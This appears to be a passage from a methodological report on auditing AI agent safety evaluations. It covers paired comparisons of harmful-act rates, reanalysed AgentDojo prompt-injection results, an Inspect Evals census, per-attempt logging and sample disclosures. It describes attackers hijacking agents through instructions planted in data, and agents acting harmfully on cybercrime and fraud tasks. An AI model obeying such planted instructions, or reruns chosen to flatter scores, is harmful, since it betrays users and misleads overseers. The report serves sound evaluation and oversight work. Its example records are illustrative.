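| | B harmful | B harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| A harmless | 9 | 301 | 310 |
| Total | 27 | 313 | 340 |

On the shared items, A's rate is 8.8 percent and B's is 7.9 percent, so the gap shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.9. The gap comes entirely from the 21 items on which the models differ, which split 12 to 9. If the models were equally harmful, each of those items would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about two thirds of the time. Pairing the results by item also makes the comparison more precise, with a standard error of 1.3 points for the gap, compared with 2.1 if the tester treated the two sets of results as unrelated.

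This comparison answers the objection that one model had easier items, but it is still selective if a model's own behaviour determined which items it finished. Model A finished 48 items that B did not, and it acted harmfully on 12 of them, or 25 percent. These items seem more likely to elicit harm. If network faults stopped B on them, the shared items give a fair comparison on the remaining, milder tasks. But if B crashed its sandbox while acting harmfully, the comparison leaves out B's worst behaviour. If B had acted harmfully on 20 of the 48, its rate on all of A's items would be 12.1 percent, higher than A's. The auditor should therefore check why each item is missing and report the bounds for both models alongside the paired result.

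Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, show how much the choice of which attempts to include can affect results. They recalculated published results from AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent through instructions planted in the data it reads, changing only the rule for which recorded attempts to include. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

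| Attempts that count | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published set | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All available attempts | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Only those in which the agent completed the user's task | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

The three models had 629 combinations of task and attack in common, while Gemini had 949. The percentages imply that attackers succeeded in 131 of Gemini's 629 published attempts but in only 3 of the other 320. Including those 320 makes Gemini look almost 7 points safer without any change in its behaviour. Comparing the models only on shared combinations removes this advantage.

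The last row reverses the order of Gemini and GPT-4o mini. It includes only attempts in which the agent finished the user's task. This selects attempts by an outcome, because an agent that follows the attacker's instructions may fail to finish that task and drop out of the count. The resulting rate can answer a narrower question about attacks that leave the user's task intact, but it is a poor basis for a general ranking. Qin and Tong classify it as a disputed reading for the same audit. Claude has the lowest rate in all three rows, so a report could state that finding with more confidence than the full ranking.

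A rule must also apply to both sides of a comparison. In a separate set of 217 records, Qin and Tong found that an original analysis had treated one kind of prediction differently on the two sides and estimated an effect of about −40 percentage points. Keeping those predictions on both sides, or dropping them from both, reduced the effect to zero.

### An interrupted run in the Inspect Evals census

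An outside auditor needs results for individual items to do any of this. Qin and Tong's August 2026 census found that these are rarely available in one large collection. They took a fixed version of Inspect Evals and tried to reconstruct published claims about each evaluation's results from public evidence. Of 129 candidates, they excluded one that they had already audited and four that depended on files without a fixed version. They could analyse 14 of the remaining 124 and had to stop on the other 110.

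Seven of the 110 came from a random sample of ten. For the other 103, the census records the first obstacle:

| First obstacle | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| The evidence could not be tied to a specific source and version | 47 |
| No outputs from several systems on the same items | 35 |
| No record of a grading model's decisions | 9 |
| Other, including two with no rule for missing outcomes | 12 |

The census shows that publishing a test and its scorer is not enough to let others check an old score. Inspect Evals mainly distributes code for running tests, and most of that code may work well, so these figures do not mean that 110 evaluations are defective. Qin and Tong searched the repository and the pages linked from it, so some logs may exist elsewhere. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate for AI evaluations in general.

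One of the ten randomly chosen evaluations, GDM InterCode CTF, involved an interrupted run. It has 78 hacking tasks, each requiring an agent to recover a hidden string. The documentation gives overall scores for two completed runs and reports that a third, with a Gemini model, stopped after 42 samples, but gives no results for individual tasks from any of the three.

Scoring the 36 unattempted tasks as zero would record failures that nobody observed. Even a model that solved all 42 attempted tasks would score only 54 percent. Leaving the run out avoids this problem but changes which systems the comparison covers.

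With results for each task, an auditor could calculate the range of possible scores on the full test. If the Gemini model had solved 30 of the 42 tasks, for example, its score would lie between 38 and 85 percent. The auditor could also compare all three systems on those 42 tasks. The documentation does not support either calculation, but a table with 78 rows and three columns of results, with the unfinished tasks marked, would have been enough for both.

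A fresh run can't show what happened in the old one, because the model, the agent program, the prompt or the tools may have changed, and even an identical set-up could produce different answers. It would show how a current system performs, which may be more useful to know.

### A record of every attempt

To make such an audit possible, the harness should write one record for each attempt, whether or not it counts towards the score.

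| Field | What it contains | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Item hash | The fingerprint of the item's content | Missing, duplicated and edited items |
| Attempt number | 1 for the first attempt, 2 for the next, and so on | Hidden or excessive retries |
| Segment | Which part of the run the attempt belongs to | Differences before and after a restart |
| Seed | The seed for the harness's random choices | Whether a retry faced the same conditions |
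| Model and route | The exact model version, provider and endpoint | Mixed runs |
| Harness version | The software release and code revision | Changes in prompts, tools or grading |
| Start and end | Both times, in one time zone | Outages, time limits and the order of attempts |
| Cause of ending | A category, with the original error message | Whether the failure belonged to the agent |
| Score | The result and the scorer's version, or "none" | The published rate |
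| Reason for replacement | Which attempt this one replaces, and why | Whether the retry rule allowed it |

In a test with several epochs, the record also needs the epoch number. Otherwise a planned second attempt looks like a retry. A record for one of the retried cybercrime tasks might read:

```
item hash       9c41e07ab2d6 (cyber_31)
attempt         2
segment         1
seed            5127730418
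model, route    example-model-2026-09-14, Provider X, EU endpoint
harness         inspect_ai 0.3.283, revision 4e1b7c9
start, end      2026-11-03 14:07:22 to 14:31:05 UTC
ended because   agent submitted its answer
score           0 (no harmful act), scorer version 3
replaces        attempt 1: provider error before first reply
```

The record of attempt 1 stays in the file, with the provider's error listed as the reason the attempt ended and "none" as its score. A rule in the manifest then determines which attempt counts.

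If the harness overwrote old attempts instead, nobody could apply a different rule or check the original one. In the 400-item example, writing the second result over the first for each duplicated item would leave 388 results with a rate of 10.3 percent, and no record of three harmful results. Overwriting would also have erased the evidence of database damage that Khurdi found in failed attempts.

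Inspect partly follows this principle. When someone edits a score, the log keeps the earlier value and can record the author and reason. Later changes to a log's tags and metadata also go into an append-only history. However, Inspect's functions let a user overwrite the original file with a changed log. Testers who need a permanent record should therefore copy each log to storage that does not allow changes, in addition to turning off the `eval-set` cleanup described earlier. Publishing a hash of the file when the run ends would let others detect later alterations.

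Keeping all the logs and attempt records takes less space than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute reports that changes in version 0.3.206 made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller. Each attempt record needs only a few hundred bytes. If the full transcripts contain dangerous material, testers can keep them private and publish just the attempt records.

### Strict and light rules for interrupted work

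Some researchers go further and plan to run the whole study in a single attempt. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether the layout of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. Panossian fixed the analysis in advance and sealed the plan with independent timestamps. The study had two stages of 320 samples each, and one of its validity checks required a single execution attempt.

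In the second stage, three steps of the analysis timed out while a program on the researcher's computer was verifying stored timestamp files. The steps had not yet read any data from their samples, and no model was involved. Panossian repeated only those three steps. All 320 samples were complete, and a check of 1,280 stored hashes found no mismatch. The software still marked the stage "INVALID" because the attempt counter had failed. Panossian published the flag and the repeated steps but treated the data as valid.

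That judgement looks right. The repetition gave no model a second attempt, and both stages failed to support the hypothesis, so accepting the data did not preserve a favourable result. But a researcher with a favourable result could use similar reasoning to excuse a serious breach. The strict rule was still useful because it made the repetition impossible to overlook. A better rule would have listed in advance the steps that researchers may repeat without affecting the outcome.

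The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, takes the lighter approach in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance advises evaluators to document any problem, consider rerunning the affected part, and record what they did. This takes little effort and suits unexpected faults. However, evaluators may decide whether to rerun after seeing the scores, and honestly documenting a selective rerun does not remove the bias.

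The strict rule suits short runs best, as with the earlier choice between reusing finished work and starting again. For long runs, testers can get most of the same protection by deciding in advance which causes permit a retry and recording every attempt. The main extra work is reading the discarded attempts, which in the 400-item example means 30 records.

### What current guidance asks for

We found no current guidance that requires the full record. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and the announcement does not prescribe any fields for a run's records.

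The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on that draft and is more specific. The table compares its recommendations with the fields in Inspect's logs.

| Field | International Network guidance | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Item hash | Asks for a version number for the evaluation, not a hash for each item | No hash, but most of the content needed to compute one |
| Attempt number | Not specified | A unique code for each item's run, and a list of errors that led to retries |
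| Segment | Asks for tags that show how runs relate to each other | Codes for each run and task; start times can help to separate segments |
| Seed | Covered only by a general request for all relevant settings | The shuffle setting, but no separate field for an item's seed |
| Model and route | Model version and provider | Model name, service address and any fallback models |
| Harness version | Code revision | Package versions and code revision |
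| Start and end | Timestamps, as an example of metadata | Both times for each item |
| Cause of ending | Asks for categories of failure | The error or the limit that stopped the item |
| Score | Full logs from the model and any grading model | The score and its edit history |
| Reason for replacement | Asks for a record of problems and remedies | An optional reason when someone marks a result as invalid |

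The guidance therefore covers settings well but individual attempts less well. It excludes safeguard and propensity tests from its scope and refers evaluators to other sources for problems specific to agent tests. The 400-item example would fall largely outside that scope, although much of the advice would still apply.

Shared formats for publishing results have a similar gap. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such format, Every Eval Ever, which stores scores for a whole test or for single items and can convert logs from Inspect and lm-eval. According to the paper, the format leaves removing duplicates to whoever analyses the data. The paper's own system adds information about the benchmark and the model, but leaves changes made during a run to linked documents, such as a registered plan. It makes no field compulsory, because earlier schemes that required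 evaluators to fill in long forms had few users.

Their data suggest that voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report omitted at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. A reader can't tell whether a restart changed a setting that the report omits.

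Software could close much of this gap without asking evaluators to fill in more forms, because the harness already has the item, attempt number, segment and error, and can record them automatically. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. For resumed runs, recording these fields is a good candidate because they take almost no effort to save and are often impossible to recover later. A person would only need to judge the cause when it is unclear and give the reason for any replacement made by hand.

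### A model disclosure

A published report does not need to print every record, but it should give readers enough to see how the interruption could have affected the score. For the 400-item example, the following paragraph would do this:

> The evaluation team planned one attempt at each of 400 items and obtained valid results for 388 (97 percent). The agent acted harmfully on 42 of these, or 10.8 percent. The other 12 items, all fraud tasks, never ran because the harness matched items incorrectly after a restart, and the provider has since withdrawn the model version. Depending on their outcomes, the rate for all 400 items would be between 10.5 and 13.5 percent, before allowing for sampling error. The run stopped once, after 250 results. The model version, provider, harness and scorer did not change after the stop. Twelve items ran twice, and the team counted the first valid result, under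 a rule set before the run. Counting the last valid result would give a rate of 10.3 percent. The team retried 30 items after provider errors, and the agent acted harmfully in 6 of those retries, compared with 36 of the 358 other results. Of the 30 interrupted attempts, 28 ended before the model replied, and the other two contain no harmful act. The team has published a record of every attempt, including those not scored.
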